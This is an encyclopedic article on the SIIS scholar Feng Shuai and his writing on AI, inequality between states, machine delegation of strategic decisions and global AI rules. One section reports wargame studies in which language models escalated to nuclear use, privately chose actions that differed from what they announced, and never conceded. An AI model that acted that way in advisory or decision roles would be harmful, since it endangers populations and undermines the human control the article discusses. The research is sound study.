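# Feng Shuai (封帅) of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies: career and writing on AI and international politics

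## Education, posts and publications

Feng Shuai (封帅) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and Russia. He is a senior research fellow at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a policy research institute under the Shanghai city government. In his work on AI, which began to appear in 2018, he examines whether AI widens the gap between strong and weak states, whether rival states will end up letting machines decide for them, and whether international rules can keep up with the technology. He wrote much of this work with colleagues, and most of it in Chinese.

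### SIIS and its researchers

SIIS dates from 1960. It says its purpose is to serve the decisions of the Communist Party and the government, mainly through policy advice, and to strengthen China's influence and voice abroad. This description appears at the back of *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (2023), a report on AI rules by Lu, Tian and colleagues, including Feng. SIIS publishes other such reports, a bimonthly journal in Chinese, *国际展望*, and an English quarterly.

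SIIS researchers are therefore both academics and advisers. They publish in scholarly journals and win state research grants, but they also write papers that end with recommendations to the Chinese government. The 2023 report is one of these advisory papers, and its last chapter sets out how China should take part in writing international AI rules. The English edition, Lu, Tian and colleagues' *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), carries the usual notice that the views are the writers' own and not necessarily those of SIIS, though the SIIS president, Chen Dongxiao, was the editor-in-chief.

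A researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) normally belongs to an institute, which covers a broad subject, and to one or more centres, most of which cover a region. The SIIS *Expert List* has nine people in Feng's institute, the Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies, and all nine also belong to a regional centre, such as the ones for Latin America and South Asia. Feng belongs to the Center for Russian and Central Asian Studies, so his combination of Russian studies and security is ordinary at SIIS. He is the only person on the list who also belongs to the Center for International Cyberspace Governance.

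SIIS set up that centre, the Center for International Cyberspace Governance, in 2018. According to the institute's page on it, the centre works on cybersecurity, the digital economy, and the security and governance of AI. It serves, or intends to serve, the government's cyberspace administration, Chinese digital companies expanding abroad, and Shanghai's plan to become a centre of science and innovation.

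### From assistant fellow to deputy director

Feng has a doctorate from East China Normal University in Shanghai, according to the staff page *Feng Shuai* at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), which doesn't give the year or subject. By 2018 he was an assistant research fellow at SIIS, a junior grade in Chinese research institutes. He signed the English-language essay *Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System in the Future* as "Assistant Fellow", the English form of that title. The essay is undated, but he must have finished it in late 2017 or later, because he cites the number of Chinese internet users in 2017 and Xi Jinping's report to the Communist Party congress that October.

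In October 2023 he was assistant to the director of the Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies. This is a management post, unlike his earlier title of assistant research fellow, which is an academic rank. By April 2026 he was the institute's deputy director. He spoke under that title at the Shanghai Forum on 25 April, as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), a research centre at Fudan University, reported in *Shanghai Forum 2026 Sub-Forum on "Global AI Governance"*. Zhao Long was the institute's director at the time.

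The SIIS staff page, also undated, adds that Feng is secretary-general of the cyberspace centre. He must have taken the post after October 2023, because the report from that month lists its first author, Lu Chuanying, as secretary-general.

Outside SIIS, he is a part-time researcher at the Russian research centre of East China Normal University, his old university, and deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai Society of International Relations, a scholarly association of which SIIS is an institutional member.

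### How he came to write about AI

In his first article on AI, published in the first 2018 issue of *Foreign Affairs Review* (外交评论), a Chinese international relations journal, Feng argued that AI would make the world more unequal. That year he also won a youth grant in international studies (no. 18CGJ013) from the National Social Science Fund, China's main state fund for social science research.

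By his own account in 2018, only a handful of research teams in China were studying AI and international relations. He had just published on the subject and so had some reason to call it neglected, but the founding dates of two research centres support his account. SIIS opened its cyberspace centre in 2018. Tsinghua University in Beijing founded its Center for International Security and Strategy on 7 November that year, with AI and international security among its main lines of research and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, as its first director.

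The government took an interest in AI before political scientists did. In his English essay, Feng cites two State Council documents, a three-year action plan for AI (2016) and the plan for developing a new generation of AI (2017), as well as Xi's call at the party congress for the "deep integration" of AI with the real economy. The plans may have drawn Feng himself to the subject. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because his institute exists to advise the government.

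Feng does not seem to have explained in print why he took up AI or how he connects it with the study of Russia. He comes closest in the English essay, where he writes near the beginning that AI severely tests traditional theories of international relations, and at the end that social scientists have a responsibility to work out precautions while the risks are still forming. Both remarks suggest a theorist's interest in AI more than a regional specialist's, and the SIIS page describes that part of his work as "theoretical research on AI and international relations". The page lists his other interests as Russian and Eurasian research and the security of China's neighbourhood.

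Feng has continued to study Russia, including in work that does not involve AI. In 2024 he published *对危机关系的多元解读* with Xue Shikun and Li Miaomiao, a study of how British academics have written about Russia since 2014. They find that the Ukraine crisis reorganised the whole British field around Ukraine, Putin and economic sanctions, and sped up the replacement of one generation of scholars by the next. They sort the scholars into four groups. The largest wants a hard line against Moscow, a growing group of "moderate critics" prefers to explain Russian conduct through theory, a third keeps to supporting topics, and a small remnant still tries to understand Russia's choices from Russia's own perspective. They conclude that the field's methods changed much less than its opinions.

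### Co-authors and publications

Two of Feng's early co-authors on AI worked at SIIS's separate institute for public policy and innovation. He and Zhou Yiqi, an associate research fellow there in 2023, argued in their article that rivalry pushes states to hand strategic decisions to machines. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance and cybersecurity who wrote with Feng about AI and national security, was the institute's deputy director. Lu is now a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, according to the profile *LU Chuanying* from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

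Lu also helped organise the special section on global AI governance in the third 2024 issue of the *Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making* (*战略决策研究*). Feng contributed an article to it with Ma Yiruo and Xue Shikun, his co-author on British Russian studies. In June 2026 he and Zhang Tianyu published an article on international organizations in the first issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance*, a new serial from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). The centre had published a summary of his Shanghai Forum talk in May, under the title *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration* (2026).

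The main publications, in order:

| Date | Authors | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, no. 1 | Feng | Article on AI and inequality between states, in *Foreign Affairs Review* |
| 2018 | Feng and Zhou Yiqi | Article on AI and the strategic behaviour of states |
| Undated, late 2017 at the earliest | Feng | Essay in English on AI and the international system |
| October 2023 | Lu and colleagues, with Feng third of seven | SIIS report on international rules for AI |
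| 2024, no. 3 | Feng, Xue Shikun and Ma Yiruo | "Global AI Governance: A Diversified Process and Competitive Landscape", in the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making |
| 2024, no. 5 | Feng and colleagues | Article on British research on Russia, in *俄罗斯研究* |
| May 2026 | Feng | Summary of his Shanghai Forum talk |
| June 2026 | Feng and Zhang Tianyu | "Research on the Role and Strategies of International Organizations in the AI Governance Process", in *Global AI Innovative Governance* |

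This is a selection. SIIS credits Feng with dozens of papers and three monographs. It does not give the monographs' titles, so it is unclear whether any of them deals with AI.

Feng Shuai is not a rare name in China, and some of these attributions are firmer than others. The English essay, the 2023 report and the 2026 talk all name SIIS as his employer. The article on British scholarship lists SIIS and the Russian research centre at East China Normal University as affiliations, and his staff page lists the same two. The evidence for the 2024 article on AI governance is that Xue Shikun wrote both of that year's papers with him and that Lu, then still at SIIS, helped to put the section together. The attribution of the June 2026 article rests on its subject and its publisher, the centre that had published his talk a month earlier. It is very unlikely that either of these last two articles is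 by a different Feng Shuai.

Seven people signed the 2023 report, including Tian Li of Peking University and two interns at the cyberspace centre, and they did not indicate who wrote which chapter. The report is therefore better evidence of what Feng was willing to put his name to than of what he would have written alone.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the international system

Feng's argument about inequality depends on a forecast about AI, and he defines the forecast's terms in the English essay. Narrow AI works only within a particular domain. It can improve with practice, but each new domain needs its own product. General AI would match human intelligence and solve problems across domains. It would also pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, and could take over most routine jobs. These abilities need not arrive together, so his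 definition leaves some doubt about when general AI would begin. His third category is superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human minds in every respect, but he leaves that subject to philosophers.

He expected the narrow stage to last a long time, for two reasons. The US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the White House, had forecast that general AI was several decades away. He also saw limits in deep learning, the method behind the advances of the 2010s, which trains networks of many layers to find patterns in large amounts of data. He wrote that it does well where the goal is clear and the data are plentiful, but that the system is a "black box" to its designers because they cannot tell which patterns a trained model has found. He concluded that general AI was very unlikely to come out of the existing theoretical framework.

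That conclusion does not follow, because not knowing how a model solves a problem doesn't limit how many kinds of problem it can solve. The large language models of the 2020s are still largely black boxes, yet a single model can write, translate and program without its makers building a new product for each task. By October 2023 Feng had put his name to a report in which Lu and colleagues took a different view, that humanity seems to have begun to touch the threshold of general AI. In the summary of his 2026 talk, he speaks of an "era of AI agents", with new capabilities spreading from the digital world into robotics, self-driving vehicles and health care. The 2018 arguments describe a world of specialised tools, so they need to be read with their date in mind.

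Feng defines the international system as the actors in world politics, the distribution of power among them and the rules they follow. He thinks states are the most important actors and will remain so, but he also counts large multinational companies, and even the worldwide community of leading AI scientists, as emerging actors. Companies pursue profit and have no legal right to use force, so they follow different rules from states, and the scientists' loyalties cross borders. Feng sees AI affecting this system in three ways. It directly changes particular fields, above all military affairs and strategic decision-making. It shifts the balance between capital and labour inside economies. The resulting changes in how countries govern themselves then affect relations between them.

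## The argument that AI makes the world more unequal

Feng made this argument in "International Relations in the Age of AI: Towards a Changing and Unequal World", his 29-page 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs Review*. His English essay is a shorter version and shares passages with the article. In the essay, he writes that AI will widen the differences in power between states and bring in "an era of growing inequalities".

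The essay probably came out in spring 2019. It is on the website of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a Beijing body that publishes the English-language *Foreign Affairs Journal*. The site numbers its articles, and Feng's is 261. Numbers 263 to 266 are the four articles listed under spring 2019 in a Sri Lankan research centre's catalogue, BCIS's *CPIFA Foreign Affairs Journal List 2025* (2026). One of them, Chong's *WTO Reform*, looks ahead to the G20 summit in Osaka that June. The winter 2018 issue is also possible, because the article numbered just before Feng's, Zhang's *World Economy in 2018*, reviews that year. Either way, Feng was still making the same case about a year after the Chinese article.

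### From the workplace to the international system

Feng begins by arguing that earlier inventions changed the tools people worked with, whereas AI can learn what people need from large amounts of data and become a "creative partner" in the work itself. He then traces AI's effects on particular fields, then on domestic institutions, and finally on the international system.

Feng argues that AI changes strategic planning and the armed forces early because both have fairly clear goals and plenty of data, conditions that suit deep learning. He expects states without AI to fall far behind in both.

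Most of the argument about inequality concerns the next step, in which AI changes the economy and then domestic politics. Feng sees the core purpose of the AI industry as replacing people in production with machines. He argues that the resulting unemployment is structural. Companies that cut staff in an ordinary recession because they are producing less hire again when business recovers, but a company that has replaced its staff with software has no reason to take them back. As AI enters more industries, more people lose their jobs and stay out of work for longer.

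He expects wealth gaps to widen at the same time. Productivity gains go to the owners of capital and do not raise wages generally, and people with low incomes or little education lose most. Large amounts of money go into industries connected with the internet and data, and he predicted that this would open a huge gap between them and traditional industries within five to ten years. A few countries monopolise AI in its early days and make enormous profits. Capital and skilled people move to the developed countries that lead in the technology, which leaves developing countries only a limited time to modernise.

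Feng then moves from economics to politics with a premise he shares with Marx, that the way a society produces things fundamentally determines who holds power in it. If production depends less on labour and more on capital and algorithms, power passes to the people who control capital and algorithms. He calls the change in the international system a "natural extension" of this change at home. This is the weakest step in his argument, and he says little about how it happens. A government can let a company run payments or supply information at home and still refuse to treat it as an equal abroad.

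Huang Zhong (2019), in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系*, a forecast of the next ten years of international relations, shared Feng's pessimism about the economy and thought AI could sharpen the contradictions of global capitalism and help bring on a more destructive economic crisis. Unlike Feng, Huang did not think AI could fundamentally change the military balance for the time being. If Huang is right, AI would have to increase inequality between states mainly through the economy, which is the slower and less certain of Feng's two routes.

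### States, companies and scientists

Feng argues that AI gives two groups more power within countries. The first is large companies. AI needs huge, long-term investment, so a few multinationals own most of the important data and the most advanced systems. Their algorithms also shape what the public sees, in ways outsiders cannot inspect. He expects these companies to gain a share of the control over finance and information that states have traditionally kept for themselves. The second group is the small community of top scientists who develop AI. For a while nobody can replace them, which gives them a large say in the technology's direction.

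Feng describes the result as a pyramid. The state keeps security, taxation, social management and the sole right to use force. Companies take over the supply of some public goods, such as data and economic information. Scientists provide basic standards and moral influence. The three support and check one another.

He expects the same arrangement to spread abroad, with companies and scientists gaining legal status as international actors. Multinationals would provide smaller countries with public goods in some areas and bargain over politics in others. Scientists would help build a global consensus.

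His most unusual prediction is that states and companies will join forces against the scientists. States need successful companies for growth and new technology but fear losing core powers to them, so the two argue over how much power to transfer. But he writes that they have "full consensus" on the scientists. Both want to limit and break the scientists' monopoly over the technology, and he expects this to become a central task of politics in the early years of narrow AI. Feng wants states and companies to preserve the good the scientists do while preventing abuse. He adds that nobody has experience of handling a monopoly of this kind.

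It is hard to see why this alliance would form. If companies own the data and the most advanced systems, as Feng says, the scientists who work for them control rather little. A leading researcher can take valuable knowledge to a competitor, but this only gives them the bargaining power of a sought-after employee. Companies also have no obvious common interest in weakening scientists, since each gains by hiring the best ones away from the others.

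Feng's forecast about companies has more support. "The Technopolar Moment", an essay published later in the American magazine *Foreign Affairs*, argues that a handful of technology companies now rival states for geopolitical influence. According to the Benton Institute's summary, it also criticizes most analysis of US-Chinese competition for being stuck in a "statist paradigm". Feng avoided that mistake early, though he is more cautious about how far companies will rise. He expects states to stay at the top and companies to hold the powers that states have handed over. Technology companies now negotiate with governments regularly, but still as businesses, without the legal status Feng predicted.

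### What Feng concludes for China

Feng saw the AI revolution as an "invaluable opportunity" for China because it would be the first industrial revolution the country entered at the technological frontier. Investors had put a lot of money into research, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu could afford to recruit talent from around the world. More than 750 million internet users supplied data and a market large enough to turn research into products. He thought government planning mattered even more. If China used these advantages and addressed its weaknesses, it could take "an important position" in the new international system.

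The essay is much better as an explanation of how inequality might grow than as a guide to reducing it. Feng argues that a few countries will take most of the gains while developing countries run out of time, but he recommends that China be one of those few. Beyond his general call for precautions, he proposes nothing to help the countries that lose, such as sharing the technology with them.

### The argument without narrow AI

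Feng's argument assumes that AI will stay narrow for a long time. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, an American study from the same year, Horowitz (2018) also reasoned mainly from advanced narrow applications. Horowitz thought AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine, which have uses across the whole economy, than like any particular weapon.

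The assumption did not last. *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, a 2025 article by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai on the comparison between AI and nuclear technology, starts from breakthroughs in general-purpose AI, with large language models as the main example. But general AI in Feng's full sense has not clearly arrived, because people still do most routine jobs.

The argument about inequality mostly still holds for general-purpose models, and the part about unemployment gets stronger. If each AI product works in only one domain, a person who loses a job there can look for work in a domain that has not been automated, as people did after earlier waves of automation. Feng would presumably reply that AI is a partner, while earlier machines were only tools. But he does not explain why new kinds of work would fail to appear this time, and his own belief in narrow AI makes that harder to explain. General-purpose models are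 part of the explanation, because a model that can do a translator's job can also do much of the office work that the translator might have turned to next.

The effect on inequality between countries is less clear. With narrow AI tools, a small country could lead in one field, such as medical imaging, without competing in any other. Few countries can afford to build a leading general-purpose model, but once one exists, a country with no AI industry can use it in every field.

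### Jobs, wages and profits

The widespread and persistent unemployment that Feng predicted had not appeared in the United States by late 2026. He may also have been wrong to expect that people with less education would suffer most, because language models compete most directly with office workers, many of whom have degrees.

Call centres illustrate his worry about developing countries. They are one way for poorer countries to sell labour to richer ones, and chatbots compete with them directly. If companies in rich countries use software for this work instead, poorer countries lose one of their chances to catch up, even if they use the same software at home.

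Feng's forecast that income would shift from labour to capital fits the American record better, at least in direction. But labour's share of income in the United States had been falling for decades before chatbots existed, so AI cannot explain the whole decline.

He was also right that some AI-related industries would pull ahead of other industries within five to ten years. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips for AI data centres, became one of the world's most valuable companies. Feng had expected the money to go to internet and data companies, and did not mention chipmakers.

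### Which countries have AI

Feng wrote that some countries would hold a monopoly on AI "for some time". This is roughly what happened in building the most advanced models, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Eight years after his article, Winter-Levy and Leicht warned in *The AI Divide* (2026) that competition between those two could leave most countries behind.

Other countries can nevertheless use AI that they could not have built. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the models. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest American ones. That lead is a much weaker monopoly than the one Feng described. But poorer countries still depend on foreign chips and developers, and most of the profit from making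 the chips and models goes abroad.

The lag may also grow. Since November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting such chips overseas because they could not import them. If they lose that access, they may release new models more slowly, and countries that rely on their free models would also wait longer. Feng expected AI to spread unevenly because it needs so much capital and talent, but in this case a government is deliberately slowing the spread.

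## The argument that rivalry hands strategic decisions to machines

Later in 2018, after his article on inequality, Feng published an article with Zhou Yiqi in the SIIS journal *国际展望* (no. 4, pages 34 to 59) about what rival states will do once they have AI. Feng and Zhou argue that states will begin by taking advice from machines and end by letting the machines decide, even if no government wants this, because each is afraid of falling behind the others.

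### The four stages of strategy

Feng and Zhou divide a state's strategic behaviour into four stages: assessing its situation, deciding on a strategy, mobilising resources and carrying the strategy out. They match each stage with something AI can do, so they expect AI to change the whole process, from the first intelligence report to the use of force.

In his English essay, Feng describes strategy as a game of incomplete information, in which each side has to estimate the other's strength, intentions, interests and resolve. Statesmen have mostly relied on their own judgement for this. Feng expects AI to attach probabilities to the risks, so that leaders choose between options with known odds instead of guessing. He also expects it to find strategies that people would not think of, and to learn an opponent's habits from repeated encounters. When it is time to act, an AI system can process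 battlefield information faster than people can and run several operations at once. Feng says little about mobilisation in the essay, but he points out that an army can train the software for one unmanned weapon and copy it to all others of the same type.

The claim about known odds is too optimistic. Deep learning estimates probabilities well when it has many similar cases to learn from, but there have been few crises between nuclear powers. Rivals also hide their intentions and plant false information, and they will do so more carefully once they know a machine is analyzing their behavior.

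### From advice to delegation

In what Feng and Zhou call the first-mover mode, a few states use AI to advise on strategy, but people still make the decisions. These states can keep officials in charge because their rivals have no AI. They stay ahead even if a minister takes a day to think over a recommendation.

Feng and Zhou's data-algorithm competition mode begins when rival states also have AI. Good advice no longer gives any state an advantage, and success depends on who has the better data and algorithms and who acts on the results sooner. If a minister takes a day to think, the other side can act in that time. Feng and Zhou expect states to respond by letting machines choose and act, and by largely giving up the human veto.

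Rivalry pushes states to delegate strategic decisions to machines because a state alone benefits if its machines outmanoeuvre the rival, but shares the harm with that rival if the machines start a war by mistake.

A small game, which does not come from the article, illustrates this. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep the human veto or to delegate. A state that delegates alone gains an advantage worth 3, and its rival loses 3. If both delegate, the advantages cancel out. Each decision to delegate also creates a risk of losing control, which lowers each state's result by 2 on average. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

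| | B keeps the veto | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the veto** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

A does better by delegating whether B keeps its veto (1 instead of 0) or delegates too (−4 instead of −5). B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get −4, although both would have got 0 if they had kept their vetoes. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state counts all of its own advantage but only half of the danger it creates, because its rival bears the other half.

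The result depends on the numbers. If the risk lowers each state's payoff by 4 instead of 2, delegating alone brings −1, and both keep the veto. Rivalry therefore produces Feng and Zhou's second mode only if governments also believe that the advantage is bigger than their own share of the danger. That belief is easy to imagine in cyber defence, where seconds count and a country can survive a mistake, but much harder to imagine for a nuclear launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Machines may still prepare the assessments those people rely on and the options they choose from.

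States that deal with each other repeatedly could also escape the dilemma if each kept the veto for as long as the other did. But each would have to know whether the other had kept it, and the satellites that photograph missile silos cannot show whether an officer studies a machine's recommendation or simply approves it.

A government may even lose its veto without deciding to give it up. Project Maven is a US military programme that analyses images with machine learning. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, an article on AI and competition between great powers, Cai Cuihong (2025) writes that the programme raised the rate of identifying targets from about 30 an hour to 80. If one person had to check every target, the time for each would fall from two minutes to 45 seconds. That person would still formally have a veto, but little time to find a reason to use it.

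### Language models in simulated crises

Delegating decisions to machines brings an advantage only if the machines decide well. Feng and Zhou treat machine decisions as close to purely rational and free of emotion. In the English essay, Feng calls AI an "objective and neutral decision-making system" that never acts on impulse or gets tired.

He was writing about deep-learning systems trained for particular tasks. Defence ministries are now also exploring language models, which are trained on human writing, including a great deal about war. Researchers have begun to test how these models behave in a crisis.

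In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side learned of the change. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

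The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. All-out nuclear war was rare. A model chose it once, and accidents turned lesser attacks or threats into it twice.

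GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated. In the eight games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six. This may have been quite rational, even though it looks like panic, because a player who is about to lose on the last turn risks little by gambling. However, there were very few games, and the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

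The more serious difficulty for Feng and Zhou is that a lack of emotion may be dangerous. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models reason about nuclear war without any such fear. Feng counts freedom from emotion as a gain in reliability, but in a nuclear crisis a frightened leader may act more safely than a model that feels no fear. Payne also offers a less comfortable explanation, which is that people might behave much as the models did under enough pressure, but have not yet been tested in that way.

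Jensen and colleagues tested whether models give consistent advice. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, worked with the company Scale AI to write 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, such as a statement that the country's survival was at stake. Eight models answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

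In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. When asked exactly the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

It is hard to call an adviser purely rational if it gives different advice in identical circumstances. Part of the variation comes from a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a government could turn it down. That would make the model's answers more consistent, but they might not be any wiser. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

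Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is easier to defend, because the two countries have different arsenals and enemies, and good advice for one might be bad for the other. The language of a question should not matter in this way, yet in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

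The two main studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons. Payne's models played games of many turns against an opponent they were trying to beat, and a game counted as nuclear after a single strike. Jensen and colleagues asked models separate questions, with no opponent to beat. Neither study gave people the same test, so neither can show that machines are more aggressive than human leaders would be. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers with a border dispute, and they argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects to using such games to guide policy without an auditable case that they are safe. Matlin thinks they should be used for now to look for failures in the AI systems that might influence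 decisions.

The experiments are stronger evidence against Feng and Zhou's description of machines than against their prediction about states. A government may still delegate decisions to an unreliable system because it believes the system is reliable, or because it thinks its rival believes it is.

### Vague goals and bureaucratic compromise

Feng and Zhou themselves point out two difficulties. States often have vague goals, and their decisions are often compromises between parts of the bureaucracy.

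These caveats matter because Feng's case for using AI in strategy depends on the goals being clear. Shooting down a missile is a clear goal, but in a border dispute a government may want to hold its ground, avoid a war, reassure its allies and protect its trade all at once. The army and the finance ministry will disagree about how much each aim matters. A machine can't settle that disagreement, because somebody has to tell it what to aim for.

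Officials who delegated decisions to a machine would therefore still have the political argument, only earlier, when they set its goals. A ministry that lost could not easily reopen the argument during a crisis, so ministries would have good reason to resist delegating. The two-state game omits this resistance because it treats each state as a single player. Real governments are likely to hand over decisions more slowly than the game implies.

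### Black boxes and unequal power

Feng and Zhou warn of two main risks. The first, black-box risk, comes from relying on systems whose reasoning people cannot explain. It grows as the systems improve, because the most valuable strategies are the ones people would not have found themselves. In the essay, Feng counts it as an advantage that AI can propose complex strategies "that human thinking patterns cannot understand". But an official who does not understand a plan has no good way to judge when to reject it.

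Language models can produce explanations of their recommendations in ordinary words, and Payne's three models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. But a written explanation may still leave out what led to the choice. It can also persuade people to accept a bad plan they would otherwise have questioned.

The first-mover mode is less safe than it sounds, because AI can cause harm even while people keep the final decision. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could help cause a nuclear war by reinforcing blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

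The second, gap risk, is the danger that AI widens the power gap between a few large states and the rest. This applies Feng's argument about inequality to strategy. Computing power is concentrated. Cai cites an October 2025 US Federal Reserve report that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74%, China's at 14% and the European Union's at less than 5%.

Weapons may spread more evenly. Cai also points out that swarms of cheap drones can wear down expensive targets such as aircraft carriers and air defences, giving middle powers a way to challenge much stronger states. Feng instead expected AI to magnify the imbalance between conventional forces. He may be right about planning and intelligence, which need a lot of computing power, but wrong about weapons that a small country can build or buy in large numbers.

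### Unmanned weapons and the threshold of war

Feng also argues in the essay that AI makes it easier to start a war. The expense of war and the loss of support at home when soldiers die both discourage leaders from fighting. Unmanned weapons reduce both, because an army can replace a destroyed drone with another running the same software, and it has fewer soldiers at risk. Feng concludes that large countries will restrain themselves less and act more aggressively, and that this will add to the arms race between them.

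The argument works best when a strong country attacks a weak one that cannot strike back. Between equals, unmanned weapons do not keep people out of danger for long, because each side can send drones against the other's soldiers and cities. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones on a huge scale and still lost very large numbers of soldiers. Feng's claim that intelligent weapons can bring casualties "close to zero" fits a limited strike much better than a long war. But leaders who believed it might start a war that they wrongly expected to be cheap and bloodless.

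### Interdependence and the US-Chinese rivalry

Feng and Zhou concentrate on what drives rivals apart, while Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives more weight to what restrains them from conflict. She writes about the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war, and asks whether AI makes such a war between China and the United States more likely.

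Feng thinks rivalry does, in some respects, hand strategic decisions to machines. Governments could count nuclear warheads during the Cold War, but they cannot measure what a rival's AI can do, so they may overestimate it and overreact. AI also gives each side more reason to strike first, since an early cyberattack could cripple the other's ability to respond. Once machines take part in decisions, a crisis may escalate faster than diplomats can work.

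Cai sets three kinds of mutual dependence against this. The first is economic. American companies design the leading chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that produce them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea do most of the advanced manufacturing. China refines rare earths, packages and tests chips, and offers an enormous market. A war would damage all of them. The second is shared danger, since neither country can protect itself alone from AI systems that go out of control. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 despite distrusting each other. The third is the research community, whose members use the same open-source software and tests and so know roughly what the other side can do. She calls the result "symbiotic rivalry", in which competition stays fierce but mutual dependence limits how far it goes.

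The two-state game shows where her argument is strong. If a state would lose trade by harming a rival, an advantage over that rival is worth less. Suppose it falls from 3 to 1, while the risk still subtracts 2 from each state's result. A state that delegates alone now gets −1, so both keep the veto. But governments can deliberately weaken this restraint. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and China is trying to make its own, partly so that each can withstand a confrontation with the other. Trade also restrains leaders only if they have time to think about it, which they may not have in a crisis that machines are escalating.

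Shared danger restrains countries less reliably than Cai suggests. As she says, it gives both countries a reason to want an agreement. But in the game, delegating decisions to machines is tempting because the rival bears half of the danger. An agreement to keep people in charge would make both countries safer, though each would still have a reason to break it in secret.

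## Security risks and the struggle over global rules

Since 2023, Feng has written repeatedly about international rules, the obvious way to restrain states that fear falling behind each other. His main finding is that states carry their rivalry into making the rules.

### Risks to national security

Feng first treated AI governance as a matter of a single country's security. In an early article, he and Lu Chuanying recommended that a government become more aware of AI's risks, build systems to govern it, strengthen its regulators and cooperate with other countries. A government can do the first three alone, but cooperation also depends on its rivals, and much of Feng's later work is about why rivals find it hard to cooperate.

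He returned to the subject in 2023 as sole author of an article in *国际安全研究* (no. 1, pages 26 to 49) that tried to map the issues AI raises for national security. *Global AI Governance* (Feng, Xue and Ma, 2024) cites that article and sorts the dangers into three levels. AI can harm people's lives, dignity and privacy. It can threaten the state, through weapons or through its effect on "political security". It can also make a whole society less stable by changing many parts of it at once.

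In Chinese official language, political security means above all the security of Communist Party rule, so a threat to the government appears on the list as a threat to the country. The list is also so broad that almost any effect of AI fits somewhere on it. This makes it useful as a checklist but not for deciding what to deal with first.

### Who writes the rules

In the SIIS report of October 2023, Lu and colleagues argue that the United Nations is leading the multilateral work on AI rules, while the United States, Britain and the Netherlands try to "monopolize dominance" over the outcome. They attribute developing countries' limited influence partly to weak AI industries and partly to those countries' own lack of motivation.

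The evidence is mostly a list of meetings and alliances. The United States coordinates AI policy with its allies through NATO, the AUKUS pact with Australia and Britain, and a joint council with the European Union. The Netherlands held a summit on military AI in February 2023 and did not invite Russia. Britain was planning the first AI safety summit for later that year, which Lu and colleagues saw as a bid for joint British and American leadership.

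This shows that Western governments coordinate, but it is weaker evidence of a monopoly. The Dutch invited more than 80 countries, and a Chinese delegate spoke at their summit. China also signed the declaration at Britain's summit, which opened on 1 November, shortly after the report came out.

Lu and colleagues also apply a double standard. They want China to turn its experience of governing AI into international rules, and they see a chance for it to become a "first mover", but when the United States tries to spread its domestic rules, they call it an attempt at control. They could reply that China works through bodies such as the UN and the G20, where developing countries have a seat, while the American groups are mostly for allies. The two approaches do differ in who takes part, but both governments want rules that suit them.

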